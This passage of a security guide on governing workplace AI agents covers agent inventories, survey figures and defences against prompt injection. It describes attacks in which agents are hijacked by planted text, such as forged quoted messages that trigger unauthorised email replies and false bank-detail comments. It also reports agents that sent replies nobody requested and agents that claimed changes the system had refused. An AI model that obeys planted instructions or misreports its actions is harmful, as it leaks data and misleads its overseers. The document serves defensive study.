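Microsoft's Agent 365 offered the broadest inventory. It lists agents that employees build in Copilot Studio, SharePoint and other Microsoft products. An administrator can also link outside platforms, including those of Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that agents on those platforms appear in the same registry. For some platforms, the registry also shows what each agent did and which tools it called. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview in which Defender assesses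 the risks of agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Vertex AI, and Claude.

According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the registry shows unpublished drafts from Copilot Studio but not from SharePoint or the simpler Agent Builder. The overview page names only the five most-used platforms, so an administrator has to open the full registry to see a rare one. Microsoft (2026) launched Agent 365 at a price of $15 per user per month when bought on its own. Defender's device discovery requires a separate licence that many small businesses lack, and Digital Matters couldn't establish whether the feature works with the cheaper version in Microsoft's small-business package.

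Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) introduced an "AI control center" in May, which brings security and governance settings together. The agents themselves are listed on a separate page, where administrators can see all of what Google calls Workspace work agents and trust each one fully, limit it to specific data or block it. Google's Agent Registry is a catalogue of approved agents, according to SecurityBrief Asia, so it won't show unapproved ones.

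CloudFuze's *How to Discover AI Agents Across Google’s AI Ecosystem* argues that Google has no shared inventory across its AI products. CloudFuze promotes a competing product, but Google's own pages do describe separate lists. Work agents can request access to all Google data unless an administrator changes the setting, and Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents* states that employees can use those agents by default. An agent can therefore appear in one of these lists without anyone having reviewed it.

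Slack lets administrators see which apps a workspace has installed and require approval for new ones. These controls cover agents that connect as Slack apps, but not those that open Slack in an employee's browser. Okta, whose software manages employees' sign-ins, expanded its Okta for AI Agents product in September 2026. The product is meant to protect an agent throughout its life cycle, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *Okta、AIエージェントの安全な運用に向け「Blueprint Alliance」を発足* (2026). A sign-in service is well placed to spot agents that use company accounts, but an agent run from an employee's personal account may never use it.

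### What to record about each agent

The example in this table is an invented agent that a support manager built without code. It reads customers' complaints and updates their records.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name, product and group | Complaint Helper, Copilot Studio, built by an employee |
| Owner and deputy | The support manager and the manager's team leader |
| Who can use it | All 40 support staff |
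| Identity used | The support manager's |
| What it reads | The complaints mailbox, Salesforce, a shared folder of refund rules |
| Who can write what it reads | Anyone with an email address |
| What it can change | Any field in a customer's Salesforce record |
| Actions that need approval | None |
| How to stop it | An administrator blocks it in the Microsoft 365 admin centre and revokes its Salesforce token |
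| Last used and last reviewed | Yesterday, and never |

Most of this information is available from an administrator's console, but the sixth field, who can write to the material the agent reads, usually isn't. According to Microsoft, Defender's record of a local agent includes the user, the device, the configured MCP servers and whether the agent approves its own actions, but not who has this write access. The article in The Hacker News proposes six inventory questions, covering where agents are created, who owns and uses them, what they connect to, their credentials, their behaviour and whether they are still active. None covers write access to what the agent reads.

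This omission is serious because an attacker needs somewhere to plant a record. To fill in the field, the company has to check the sharing settings of everything the agent reads and record the widest group that can add content to any of it. An agent that reads 20 private folders and one public mailbox should have "anyone with an email address" in its entry.

The owner should be a current employee who understands what the agent does, with a deputy in case the owner leaves. Microsoft's admin centre flags agents without owners, so those are an easy place to start. The identity field should state whose access each connection uses.

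The entry for stopping the agent should describe a method that somebody has tried, because Summer Yue's stop commands failed. It should also cover any tokens and saved sign-ins. Few companies seem prepared for this. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

### Estimating how many agents are still missing

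A company can use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many agents appear in neither. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose that OAuth grants reveal 60 agents and a staff survey reveals 50, with 30 appearing in both. The survey found 30 of the 60 agents on the OAuth list, or half. If it also found half of all the agents in the company, the 50 it found imply a total of 100:

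Estimated total = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different agents (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are on neither list. Numbers this small are subject to chance error, so the true total could be anywhere from about 84 to 115, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other agent to be on the second. This is often false, because both sources tend to find the same easy cases. An employee who is open about using an agent will mention it in a survey and will probably connect it in the normal way, while someone who hides an agent may do neither.

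Suppose a company has 200 agents, and employees use 100 openly and 100 discreetly. Each source finds half of the open ones and a tenth of the discreet ones, so each finds 60. Of these, 26 appear in both sources: 25 open and one discreet. The formula then gives (60 × 60) ÷ 26, or about 138. Since the two sources found 94 different agents between them, the company would believe it had 44 left to find when it had 106.

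An agent that neither source can detect is even worse, because it can't affect the estimate. If a company had the 100 agents in the first example and another 40 that ran on personal phones and read forwarded work email, the estimate would still be 100.

The estimate can also be too high. A device scan and a registry of cloud agents cover different places, so they would have few agents in common however many the company had. If they found 60 and 50 agents, with five in common, the formula would give 600. Failing to recognise the same agent under two names also raises the estimate. If the company missed 10 of the 30 matches in the first example, its estimate would rise from 100 to 150. It is therefore better to match entries by employee and connected account than by product name, and to make a separate estimate for each of the four groups.

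The company could also pick 40 employees at random and go through their connected accounts with them. If this turned up 12 agents and six were already in the inventory, the inventory would cover roughly half of the agents in use. The sample is small and some employees may not disclose everything, but the check doesn't depend on having two lists that miss different agents.

### How common unapproved agents are

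Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for finding or controlling agents. In August 2026, Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* reported the most widely repeated figure, that four in five AI tools had no IT oversight. The table compares it with the two surveys described in IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* and Çıtak's *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, and Borah's article.

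| Finding | Sample | Company with an interest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of AI tools had no IT oversight | Data from 62 large enterprises | Reco, which sells agent security |
| 82% of respondents had discovered an unknown agent in the past year | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security, which paid for the survey and helped write it |
| 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity | 750 leaders in information management, security or AI | AvePoint, which sells data governance software |
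| 71% had AI tools that reach core business systems, and 16% governed that access effectively | 235 CISOs and other senior security leaders | Saviynt, which sells identity software |
| 47% of AI use in enterprises was through personal accounts | Not stated | Akto, Borah's employer, which sells agent security |

Reco's figure comes from its own platform data rather than people's opinions, which is a strength. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the same companies had authorised 79% of their third-party applications, so they weren't simply careless about software. But companies that use a product for finding hidden AI may not be typical.

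The figure also counts tools, not how much people use them. Suppose a company has two approved assistants that 5,000 employees use every day, and eight unapproved browser extensions with one user each. 80% of its AI tools would have no oversight, but they would account for well under 1% of its AI use. Reco's total also includes extensions and MCP servers, so quoting it as "four in five agents" would be inaccurate.

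Reco also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and medium-sized companies. Lagonsin describes the sample as large enterprises, so it isn't clear which companies this number covers.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents reported discovering a previously unknown agent in the past year. The Alliance's headline said that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the agents respondents reported had already been found. This result may be compatible with the 68% of respondents who were confident of their visibility, although the Alliance sees a contradiction, because a company with good discovery tools will find more agents than a company that never looks. The survey is more useful on where the agents turned up. About half of respondents mentioned internal automation or scripts, and 40% mentioned software with built-in automation.

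The AvePoint result, 21.1%, looks much less alarming, but it reflects whether respondents could account for unsanctioned agents, not whether they had any. AvePoint also asked about AI tools in general. The share of organisations that couldn't tell whether employees were using unsanctioned tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. That might mean visibility got worse, or that more leaders realised how little they could see.

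Together, these figures make it likely that most large companies have some agents they don't know about. But a CISO can't apply them to a particular company, and would learn more from spending a week on that company's own OAuth grants.

Some of the tools companies find will be powerful. Reco examined 500 published MCP servers and found that half could run commands on the computer that hosts them, 62% could read files and reach the internet, and 40% could do all three. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, mistakenly gives 62% as the share with all three abilities. Reco chose the servers from a public software library, so the figures don't show how many are in use at companies.

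### Whether to block unapproved agents

Many security specialists argue against blocking unapproved agents. In *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward*, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025) write that bans on earlier AI tools often led employees to use them secretly. They recommend educating staff and offering approved agents with safeguards. According to the article in The Hacker News, a hard ban likewise makes the use of agents even harder to see.

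The evidence that bans lead employees to hide more agents is thin. Chuvakin and Kaganovich only "presume" that agents will follow the same pattern, and they illustrate the danger with three invented scenarios. Both work for Google Cloud, which sells agents, and Token Security sells a product for finding hidden ones. No published study appears to measure whether employees hide more agents after a ban. The argument is still plausible, since people who save an hour a day with an agent have a good reason to keep it.

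People disagree about blocking partly because they treat all blocks as the same. A firewall that blocks an AI company's website doesn't stop an employee from reaching it on their phone. Microsoft's block on OpenClaw, which can take up to eight hours to apply, prevents the common ways of running it on managed Windows computers, but an employee could still run it at home. Refusing the agent's OAuth grant is much more effective, because the workplace tool then rejects the agent's calls wherever it runs. An employee could get around this by forwarding email to a personal account or letting an agent use a signed-in browser, but those workarounds take more effort and are harder to mistake for permitted use.

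Administrators can also easily block AI features in approved software if the supplier provides a switch that works. PromptArmor's result with Rovo's web search setting is a reason to test such switches.

Offering approved agents has limits. Employees will ignore an approved assistant that can't do the job, such as a chatbot without access to the mailbox they want sorted. Approval also doesn't make an agent safe, as EchoLeak showed with Copilot. In one of Chuvakin and Kaganovich's scenarios, an unapproved email agent misreads a client's message and sends out confidential details. An approved agent could make the same mistake. Having a person check the email before it goes out would prevent the leak.

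For most companies, the best policy is probably to refuse new grants of access to work data by default, offer an approved agent for the most common tasks, and answer requests for others within days. If a request takes three months, employees will have a strong incentive to bypass the process. Existing agents need more care, because a department may depend on one that nobody in IT knew about, and cutting it off without warning could stop legitimate work.

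A company can also test whether blocking unapproved agents leads its own staff to use them secretly. It could record how much email employees forward to personal addresses, and how often company devices contact AI services, for a month before and a month after the block. A clear rise in forwarding would suggest that people are working around the block and that the approved agent doesn't meet their needs.

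## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads hostile text

After a company has identified its agents, it still has to decide how far to trust their models. If a model could reliably ignore instructions planted in emails and documents, the company could give the agent broad access and worry mainly about accidents. If the model can't do this, the software around it has to limit the damage the agent can do.

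### Can a model learn to ignore planted text?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the centre's David C, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and other text, so filters, training and labels can only try to add one.

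David C therefore advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model. This argument is based on how models work, but it isn't a proof, and training could still make the failure very rare.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't be enough to prevent prompt injections. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent has to know whether the head really approved the refund, because it would reject genuine requests if it ignored all such statements and pay false ones if it believed them.

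They also prove that if an agent has exactly the same information about a genuine payment request and a forged one, a better model can't lower both the rate of wrongful payments and the rate of wrongful refusals. The agent must pay either request with the same probability, p. It wrongly pays the forged request with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays 30% of such requests pays 30% of the forgeries and refuses 70% of the genuine ones.

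The theorem applies only when the information is identical, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge may not be the case in every deployment. If the agent can look up the approval in an expense system that the attacker can't edit, it can tell the two requests apart. The argument is therefore a good reason to give agents a way to check important claims, rather than to stop using agents.

### Testing the argument

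A common defence is a filter that screens text before the agent reads it. To test filters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Given one random email of each kind, two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, picked out the false claim 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

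This was a hard test for the filters, because an email can't show what its recipient has permitted. But a company that buys a filter to protect against planted text may not realise that the filter misses this kind.

Training can also have side effects. SecAlign is Meta's Llama 3.3 with extra training to resist injections. When the user asked only for a summary, ordinary Llama replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, and SecAlign replied to 88%. Both models replied to neutral emails nearly as often (50% and 85%), so the false claim made little difference. The main problem was that both models often sent replies the user hadn't requested.

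When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the emails to mislead another copy of itself, unauthorised replies rose from 0.67% of cases to 96.7%. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacking model had three separate runs and could revise its email up to 15 times per run. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and include it in the quoted thread. The best rewritten emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%.

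The setup favoured the attacker, which had the agent's standing instructions. Those instructions told the agent to send appropriate replies without asking the user, and its only tool was for sending email. A real email system could check whether the user had ever sent the quoted message, and a user who saw the forgery would probably recognise it. The 96.7% figure therefore shows how badly an agent can do when it has to judge alone whether a quoted message is real, and a well-designed email assistant should do much better.

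### What the lowest attack rates leave out

Developers' own tests are much more encouraging. Anthropic now uses a test it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. The test has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. The table combines its results with those in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6.

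| Claude model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards, within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
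| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says that the model was the company's most robust yet on the external injection test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the report on version 5.2 has a separate section on prompt injection.

The results for Opus 5 are a real improvement, but the published figure covers only 15 attempts, and an attacker can send emails for months. On an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. No attack succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of real ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could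 still be about 2.3%.

Safeguards around the model also provide much of the protection. They cut the browser attack rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, but a company that uses the same model in another supplier's product may not get these safeguards. Opus 5's failures with replaced programs in APEX-Harm and the two rows for Opus 4.6 also show that results from one setting don't carry over to another.

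A model that resists planted instructions can still accept false claims, a weakness that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation "somewhat more readily than Opus 5", despite its record score on the injection test.

Newer models aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Anthropic disclosed this under a more reassuring headline. Comparing companies is even harder, partly because OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, according to VentureBeat.

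A CISO should prefer a model with a low attack success rate, since it will prevent many attacks without restricting the agent's access. But a success rate of 0.2% is still too high for an agent that can change any supplier's bank details.

### Filters against an attacker who adapts

Many tests of filters use a fixed set of attacks, so a filter can do well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt. Its system first ranks known attacks by how often they work. A language model then analyses why some failed and writes a new one, which the system tries on the protected agent. The system repeats this six times for each target. The attacker sees only whether an attempt succeeds and doesn't know which defence the agent uses.

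The table shows the results for three filters on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adapted attack succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked in 0.3% of cases without any defence, so a filter tested on that model would appear to block nearly every attack even if it did nothing.

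Filters also remove text that the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the task completion rate by a quarter to a half on every model, even without an attack. A filter is still worthwhile if it stops crude attacks without disrupting the agent's work, but a company should measure both effects on its own documents. David C recommends particular caution about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

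The risk also depends on how the user words the request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside text. Some named the action and every detail, such as a new address. Others named the action but left a detail to a file, such as the amount of a bill. The vaguest told the agent to do whatever a to-do list said. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the vaguest tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. As in the supplier example, the user has already given the command, so the attacker doesn't need to. Employees can therefore reduce the risk a little by naming the action they want.

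### Separating reading from writing

A company can limit the damage by splitting the work between two agents. The first reads outside text but can't change or send anything, and the second can make changes but never sees that text.

Dividing the work between two agents helps only if the first agent can't pass the hostile text to the second. If the first agent writes a free-form summary, the planted instruction may survive in it and mislead the second agent. It is safer for the first agent to fill in a form with fixed choices. Suppose a support agent reads incoming email and returns only one of eight categories and one of three levels of urgency. An attacker who completely controls that agent can choose among only 24 results. At worst, the attacker can send a ticket to the wrong queue, but can't use the second agent to export the customer list.

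The form discards any information it has no field for. For example, a category alone can't convey that a customer's replacement part arrived broken and that a technician is coming on Thursday. Adding a free-text field would preserve these details but let hostile text through again. The company could instead show the original email to an employee and keep free text away from the agent that makes changes.

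The two agents also need separate permissions and connections. Splitting the work achieves little if they share an account or can recruit each other, as the ServiceNow agents did.

### Fixed fields and recipients

Setting an agent's permissions field by field, the remedy for Tenable's free-holiday example, works regardless of how the attacker misleads the model. A company can limit recipients in the same way. It can give an agent a tool that replies only to the person who opened a ticket, with no field for another address, or restrict an internal reporting agent to one channel. An attacker then can't make the agent send confidential data to a new address.

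Restricting an agent to fixed recipients doesn't protect data if the attacker is one of them. In the Atlassian demonstration that Willison discussed, the attacker had opened the ticket, so a rule allowing replies only to that person would still have let the agent send the data to the attacker. The company therefore has to limit what the agent can put in a reply as well as who receives it. Web addresses also count as recipients, because an image request can carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak.

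A stricter version fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an employee digitally signs a sequence of permitted steps. Software releases one step at a time and rejects any tool call whose details don't match that step. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in the paper's tests. The system suits tasks that always follow the same procedure, such as a monthly financial report, but Weng and colleagues exclude agents that freely choose their tools as they work. Even for suitable tasks, someone has to write and sign the steps correctly.

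### Rules against dangerous combinations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" leads to a simple rule for preventing theft: an agent shouldn't combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, extends this to harmful changes. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- It can process untrusted input.
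- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change data or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

An agent that answers customers' emails from private account records has all three abilities. The company could remove its ability to act by having it draft replies for an employee to send, or remove its access to private data by giving it only public product manuals. Limiting the agent to colleagues' emails is less reliable, because colleagues forward messages from outsiders and attackers can take over colleagues' accounts.

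These rules are easy to apply with an inventory of who can write the text that each agent reads. However, two abilities can still be enough to do harm. An agent that reads suppliers' comments and edits a public delivery schedule has no access to private data, but one false comment could still send 20 lorries to the wrong warehouse.

Applying the rule to only one session leaves another gap, because a summary of a hostile email may not show where the text came from, and the next agent can mistake it for an internal document. The rule works only if the company keeps treating text as untrusted after an agent has copied or summarised it.

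David C highlights an even simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem but is very restrictive. The agent couldn't open a customer's internal file to answer the customer's question, although human support workers do this routinely.

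### How CaMeL works

Some newer designs let an agent use private data and untrusted text in the same task while controlling how one affects the other. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. David C describes their work as one of the first major publications on designing systems to prevent injection.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find a delivery date in some project notes and email it to the company's contact at the customer. Outside suppliers can edit the notes, and one has added an instruction to forward the price list as well. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

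1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the date, finds the contact's address in the customer records and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software runs this program. The notes can't add a step to it.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns the date. It has no tools, so the planted instruction can't make it send the price list.
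4. The software keeps a label with each value that records where the value came from and who may see it. The date came from the notes and the address from the customer records.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might accept a recipient's address only from the user or the customer records.
6. If a value breaks a rule, the software refuses the call or asks the user.

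The labels matter most when the program must use a value from untrusted text. If the manager had told the agent to take the contact's address from the notes, a supplier could have replaced that address with another. The program would still have the right steps, but the check before sending would reject the address because of its source.

CaMeL doesn't check whether a value is true. If the supplier changes the delivery date in the notes, the email will contain the wrong date, because the rules allow dates from that source. CaMeL also depends on someone writing suitable rules. A rule that accepts bank details from comments would let the false account number in the supplier example through.

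Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it reduced the share of tasks completed more than any other on four of the five models. A newer design, ROPE, applies a narrower check, allowing a sensitive detail only if it can trace that detail back to the user. ROPE reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, and attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time for any type of request. Several of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Microsoft has its own design for controlling information flow, called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

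### When the agent has to follow outside instructions

CaMeL's plan is its main strength, but it becomes a problem when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. An agent buying office supplies may reach a page that tells it to log in first, and then need a code from an email. It has to follow these outside instructions to finish the purchase.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 such tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task contains at least one helpful outside instruction and requires the agent to change its plan along the way. The average task takes about seven steps across three applications. In AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers have most often used for these defences, only 6 of 97 tasks require such replanning. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

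| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10% | 2% |
| Progent, which updates the agent's permissions as it works | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which checks changes to an initial plan | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also scored zero on both measures with the three other models in the main comparison, as would an agent that did nothing. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that CaMeL's fixed plan handles badly. CaMeL should do much better with a request such as sending a file to a named colleague.

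SecAlign, the model with extra training, had one of the best balances of task completion and security in AgentDyn, completing 55% of tasks with an attack success rate of 9%. But in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, it sent more unauthorised replies than ordinary Llama. The two results may have the same cause, since a model that is more inclined to act will finish more tasks and also take more actions that nobody requested. A company that looked at only one of these tests could misjudge the model.

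AgentDyn probably underestimates how often a determined attacker would succeed, because it used one standard attack that Li and colleagues acknowledge is weak against the newest models. The drop in completed tasks is the more useful finding.

Another approach lets the agent read and replan, then checks what caused the action it proposes. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent's decision with a cleaned version of the outside text, without carrying out the action. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the original text probably caused it, and the system removes the suspect instructions and continues. In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, the agent completed 76% of tasks under attack, and false alarms occurred in 2% to 5% of harmless cases. The method will probably have more trouble when the user wants the agent to follow outside text, because a legitimate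 action then also depends on that text.

A CISO can estimate how much of an agent's work could follow a fixed plan by taking 50 recent requests and counting those whose steps someone could have written down beforehand. If 45 qualify, the company could use a design like CaMeL for them and leave the other five to an employee. If only ten do, it will need a more flexible agent with less access.

### What a person should approve

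Human approval can cover cases where an agent lacks the information to judge a claim. For example, a manager knows whether they authorised a refund, and can phone a supplier to confirm a change of bank.

The software has to enforce this approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested what happens when approval is only a written instruction. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to an outsider. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Telling the models that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced the rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12% of cases. An email tool that won't send without approval would have stopped those messages too.

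The approval request should come from the tool call itself, because a misled agent may describe its action wrongly. For the supplier's new bank details, the reviewer would need to see something like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact change | The supplier's name, with the old and new account numbers |
| Source of the new value | A comment from an account outside the company, with a link |
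| User's request | Update the supplier's record from the comments |
| Consequence | Friday's £10,000 payment will go to the new account |
| Way to check | A phone number that was on file before the comment appeared |

An approval request that says only "Update supplier record?" leaves out every detail that could raise suspicion. The approval also has to come through a channel the requester doesn't control. In the BodySnatcher attack, the requester did control it.

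People may stop reading approval requests carefully if they get too many. This problem, called approval fatigue, is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how quickly it affects employees who supervise office agents. Suppose an agent requests approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful request about once every 25 working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. If the agent asked only about the four riskiest actions a day, and these included all the harmful ones, one request in 100 would be harmful. Spending a minute on each request would then take the reviewer four minutes a day.

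A company can measure reviewers' fatigue by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they should reject, such as a change to a fictional supplier's account. If reviewers approve most of these, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard for real payments.

Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone outside the company, such as changing bank details or access rights, deleting many records, publishing a post or sending confidential information to a new recipient. It makes less sense for reading a file or saving a private draft. Ordinary edits to a document with a version history usually don't justify it either, since later checks can catch many of the errors.

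Requiring frequent approval also defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Li and colleagues found that agents often left tasks unfinished because they stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before fetching a login code from email. The researchers had to instruct the agents to continue without asking. An agent working overnight would have to wait until morning for approval, which is acceptable for a change to bank details but not for an urgent support ticket.

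### Choosing between the limits

Most companies will need several of these limits, and the right combination depends on which work they can afford to give up.

| Limit | Attack it stops | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Planted commands with familiar wording | Tasks that need harmless text the filter removes |
| Separate reader with a fixed form | Outside text that tries to control tools | Replies that depend on details the form leaves out |
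| Permission for single fields | Changes to prices, bank details or other protected fields | Legitimate changes to those fields |
| Fixed recipients | Sending data to an address the attacker supplies | Writing to new contacts |
| Rule of Two | Attacks that need untrusted input, private data and outside action in one session | Answering customers from private records without supervision |
| Privileges that drop to the author's | A stranger's use of an employee's access | Using internal records to handle a stranger's request |
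| Signed steps | Any tool call that differs from the signed procedure | Work in which the agent chooses its own steps |
| CaMeL | Text that adds a step or supplies a value from a forbidden source | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer recognises | Fast or unattended work |

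## Recording, checking and undoing agents' changes

Limits on an agent's access don't stop it from entering a wrong delivery date in a field it has permission to edit. When someone finds such an error, the company must work out which agent made it, where the value came from and what else it affected. This is much easier if the company's systems recorded the change properly when it happened.

### What a useful record contains

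The table shows what a company would need to know about the agent that replaced a supplier's account number because of a false comment.

| Part of the record | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The purchasing agent and its version | Stop the right agent and find its other changes |
| Person it acted for | The purchasing manager | Ask what the manager wanted |
| Request | Update the supplier's record from the comments | Judge whether the agent went beyond its task |
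| Sources read | The delivery schedule and each comment on it | Find the false comment and any other agent that read it |
| Tool call | An update to the bank account field, with the time and result | Confirm that the system accepted the change |
| Old and new value | Both account numbers | Restore the old number and search for copies of the new one |

The workplace tool, or software between it and the agent, should record the agent's changes. The agent's own account isn't good enough, since agents in the Era benchmark often reported making changes that the system had refused.

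If one agent passes work to another, the record also needs to show every agent in the chain. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) describes a log column on the Snowflake data platform that lists every agent involved in opening data for a user, from the agent nearest the data access back to the first.

The sources an agent read before making a change are the hardest part to record. An agent that runs a program can open files through it without making a separate tool call for each one. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that *S-Bus* (2026), a system that uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they read, missed 74% of reads in a test on programming tasks. An office agent that works only through connectors should be easier to follow, but even a complete list of what it read wouldn't show which text caused the change.

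### What the main tools logged by late 2026

No major workplace tool appears to put all six parts in one record.

| Tool | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The agent, the user, and the items that Copilot read, created or modified | Old and new values, and the text of the request |
| Google Workspace | The automated flow, its owner, and the file it edited or email it sent | Older flows and most other agents |
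| Jira | A field's old and new values | The Rovo agent, because the history names only the user |
| Salesforce | A field's previous value, who changed it and when | Fields that the company doesn't track |

According to Microsoft's guide, Copilot's audit log includes identifiers for the user's prompt and Copilot's response. To read the text, an investigator can use eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding legal evidence, which also covers full Cowork conversations. But Cowork doesn't appear on Microsoft's AI observability page, so an administrator who checked only that page would miss it.

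A single action can leave traces in several logs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber examines an email that an agent sent to an outsider on a user's behalf. The email log identified the agent and the user but gave one of Microsoft's network addresses. A second log gave the true address, and a third gave the agent's name and permissions. None contained the user's request. The agent also hadn't saved a copy of the email to the Sent folder.

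Google improved its logs in August 2026. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (Google, 2026) announced that log entries for Drive edits and Gmail messages would identify the Studio flow (an automated task) and its owner, but only for newly created flows. Administrators can also filter for actions by an agent, though the details cover only Studio flows so far, according to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*. Other entries show which Drive files (Google, 2024) and Gmail messages (Google, 2025) Gemini opened for a user.

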